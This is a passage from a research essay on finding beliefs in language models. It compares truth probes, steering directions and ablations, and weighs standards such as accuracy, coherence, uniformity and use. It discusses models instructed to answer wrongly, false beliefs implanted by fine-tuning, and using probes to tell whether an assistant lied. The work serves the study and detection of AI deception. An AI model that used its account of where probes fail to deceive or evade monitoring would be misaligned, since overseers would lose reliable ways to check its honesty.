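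Marks and Tegmark's explanation, that a probe tilts its direction to cancel interference, can account for a gap of this kind. Suppose truth raises the first of two components by 1 on average and leaves the second unchanged. Both components also vary randomly, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best direction for reading truth is then (1, −0.8). If the variation is normally distributed, this direction ranks a true statement above a false one 88 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for (1, 0), the difference between the averages for true and false statements. But a push along (1, −0.8) moves the first component only 78 percent as far as an equally long push along (1, 0), because part of the push goes into the second component.

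Both directions may belong to the same state. Multiplying (1, −0.8) by the covariance matrix of the noise gives (0.36, 0), which points the same way as (1, 0). A researcher could read a single representation with one direction and steer it with the other. In such cases the conflict comes from using one direction for both reading and steering.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a gap that is harder to explain this way. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly and analyzed its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They then ranked the features by their weight in a truth probe and, separately, by their effect on the model's output. The tops of the two lists overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing 16 features that ranked highly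 on both lists flipped 13 percent of the answers, while removing 16 that ranked highly only by probe weight flipped 6 percent and removing random features flipped 1 percent.

Even the shared features didn't clearly behave like a belief. Removing them flipped the answers to 90 of 800 statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the answers became no more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues argue that the removal took away evidence for "True", but removing a general tendency to answer "True" would produce much the same pattern.

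Some probe readings may appear to play no part in a model's answers only because the tests were weak. In an experiment described in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered the truth perfectly, but small pushes along its direction had no effect on a trained model's answers to a rival. The model never answered the rival truthfully, so the experiment could have detected only an increase in truthful answers. Weak probes are another possible cause. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares directions that predict when models give in. Removing directions with scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, although the weaker one was statistically significant, while removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the behaviour by 4.8 percentage points. Sadeghi and Becker's probes were nearly perfect, however, so weak probes can't explain their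 results.

In the opposite case, a candidate belief is inaccurate but influences what the model does. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a finding by Slocum and colleagues that fine-tuning can give a model false beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge, though beliefs that contradict basic facts about the world remain fragile. If a model relies on an implanted falsehood when it gives advice, the falsehood does well on use but badly on accuracy. Its inaccuracy is no reason to deny that the model believes it. Yamin and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a decision-maker who holds an inaccurate belief in good faith and one whose stated probability doesn't govern its decisions.

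Herrmann and Levinstein can accept both points because they require accuracy only on suitable questions, so a false belief found on other questions can count as a discovery about the model. The conflict returns if the model's false beliefs are so widespread that researchers can't find enough questions it should get right.

### Uniformity and use

The direction that applies to the most subjects may have little to do with the model's output. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues steered a model and found that directions specific to one domain improved its answers slightly, while the general direction made them worse. They suggest that universal directions could be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

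If a model has a separate mechanism for each subject, no single direction can satisfy both uniformity and use well. Each direction the model uses covers only one subject, so a direction that covers every subject is the researcher's combination of them. Herrmann and Levinstein allow more sophisticated methods, such as one that identifies what a sentence is about and then reads the matching direction. Researchers could still test use one subject at a time. But if the method is only a list of subjects and their directions, it can't be applied to a subject that isn't on the list.

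### Coherence and uniformity

One instance of a model can be consistent throughout a conversation but differ from the next instance. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.1 in one conversation, and 0.3 and 0.7 in another. Each pair is coherent. A researcher who asks about the claim in the first conversation and the negation in the second will get 0.9 and 0.7, which add up to 1.6. Averaging the conversations gives a coherent 0.6 and 0.4, but neither instance holds those credences.

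Herrmann and Levinstein define uniformity across subjects rather than conversations, so this variation doesn't violate it directly. If the conversations contain different evidence, the credences ought to differ. A problem arises when a conversation changes how a researcher should read the activations, as the one about chakras seemed to do for its own topic. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that the cause is hard to establish because a new context can change what a model believes, start it playing a role or give it a reason to mislead, and its answers may look the same in all three cases.

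Simple tests of coherence can miss a probe that swaps "true" and "false" throughout a subject, because its values for a claim and its negation still add up to 1. Testing combinations of claims would expose the swap. If the right credences are 0.8 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.64 for "A and B", the reversed probe gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.36, which makes the combination more likely than either part.

The richness requirement also applies to sentences that combine topics, such as "Paris is in France and seven is larger than two". A method can't handle all such sentences coherently if it reads geography and arithmetic in unrelated ways. Coherence therefore supports uniformity when it is required across all topics. The two conflict mainly when researchers test coherence within one topic or conversation at a time.

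### Faulty beliefs or faulty instruments?

When a model's reported credences don't fit any single set of probabilities, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) allows two explanations. The model's beliefs may break the rules of probability, or the method of measuring them may not report them faithfully.

Repeated measurement can help separate persistent incoherence from random variation. Potash asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of each model's incoherence remained after allowing for random differences between wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap of 0.26, but the persistent part was 0.11 for GLM, with an interval that included zero, and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging several answers should therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but not Gemini's.

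A contradiction that persists when a test is repeated may still come from the instrument rather than the model's beliefs. For example, a probe trained only on affirmative statements will misread "not" every time. Researchers would need to check with a different instrument, such as a probe trained on other data or a set of choices that depend on the claim. If both find the same contradiction, it is more likely to be in the model.

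Some conflicts would remain even if researchers had perfect access to a model. They could replace a weak probe or find the right direction for steering, but they would still face the lottery problem for all-or-nothing beliefs, and they couldn't find a single shared mechanism in a model that had only separate ones.

### Four ways to choose

Suppose researchers have scored three candidates from 0 to 1 on each standard, with these invented results:

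| | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

If a candidate must score at least 0.6 on every standard, only B qualifies. If the standards have equal weight, A wins. If use comes first and the other standards only break ties, C wins. A researcher might instead choose by purpose, using A to monitor what a model treats as true and C to predict or change what it does.

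Requiring a minimum score on each standard reflects the idea that each one rules out something the others miss. Candidate A might detect a property very accurately even though that property has almost no effect on the output, and no amount of accuracy would make up for that. But someone has to choose the minimum, and a sharp cutoff fits poorly with standards that come in degrees. At 0.75, none of the three candidates would qualify, and a candidate that scored 0.74 on every standard would fail just as one that scored 0.1 would.

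Weighting the standards takes account of how well each one is met, but it lets a high score on one standard make up for a low score on another, and the choice of weights can decide the result. If use counts for half the total and the other three standards for a sixth each, C scores 0.76, B 0.70 and A 0.67, which reverses the order of A and C.

Weights also need a common unit. Paleka and colleagues measure different kinds of incoherence by the profit that a trader could be certain of making against the forecaster. By their formula, credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation score about 0.01. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from a total of 1, but they score about 0.06 because an error matters more near certainty. The Brier score can likewise put accuracy and coherence on one scale, where a total that exceeds 1 by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the score. No comparable measure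 converts a loss of uniformity into a gain in use.

Ranking the standards in a strict order avoids the need for a common unit, but it lets tiny differences on the first standard decide the result. If use comes first, a candidate that scores 0.91 on use and 0.1 on the other three standards beats C. Putting use first makes most sense after a minimum has excluded such candidates. The most defensible of these rules is probably to require a minimum on all four standards and then compare the remaining candidates in a way that suits the researcher's purpose, although there may be no candidates left to compare.

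### One belief or several tools?

Herrmann and Levinstein want a single representation to serve all their practical purposes, from explaining a model's success to checking its honesty. If nothing meets the standards, they think talking about the model's beliefs would be unhelpful, or at least "significantly less helpful".

A pluralist can reply that few people need one candidate to meet every standard. A hospital that wants to know when an assistant will recommend a test can use the assistant's stated probability, if that predicts its recommendations. A researcher who wants to correct a factual error needs a state that affects the output, but it needn't do so on every subject. Smolin and Wilder, who judge beliefs by how well they predict behaviour, argue that describing the behaviour precisely also helps researchers decide what mechanism to look for. Yamin and colleagues think that tests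 of behaviour and of activations are both valuable because belief is so hard to define.

A pluralist has to be careful when drawing inferences from one purpose to another. Suppose a probe gives a low reading for "This drug is safe", and an assistant tells a patient that the drug is safe. If the probe reads a state that the assistant uses as a belief, the low reading is evidence of a lie. If the probe is accurate but reads a state the assistant doesn't use, the assistant may have made an honest mistake while the network contained better information. To accuse the assistant of lying, a researcher would have to connect the probe's reading to the assistant's other choices, for example by editing the state and checking whether the assistant also changes which drug it recommends.
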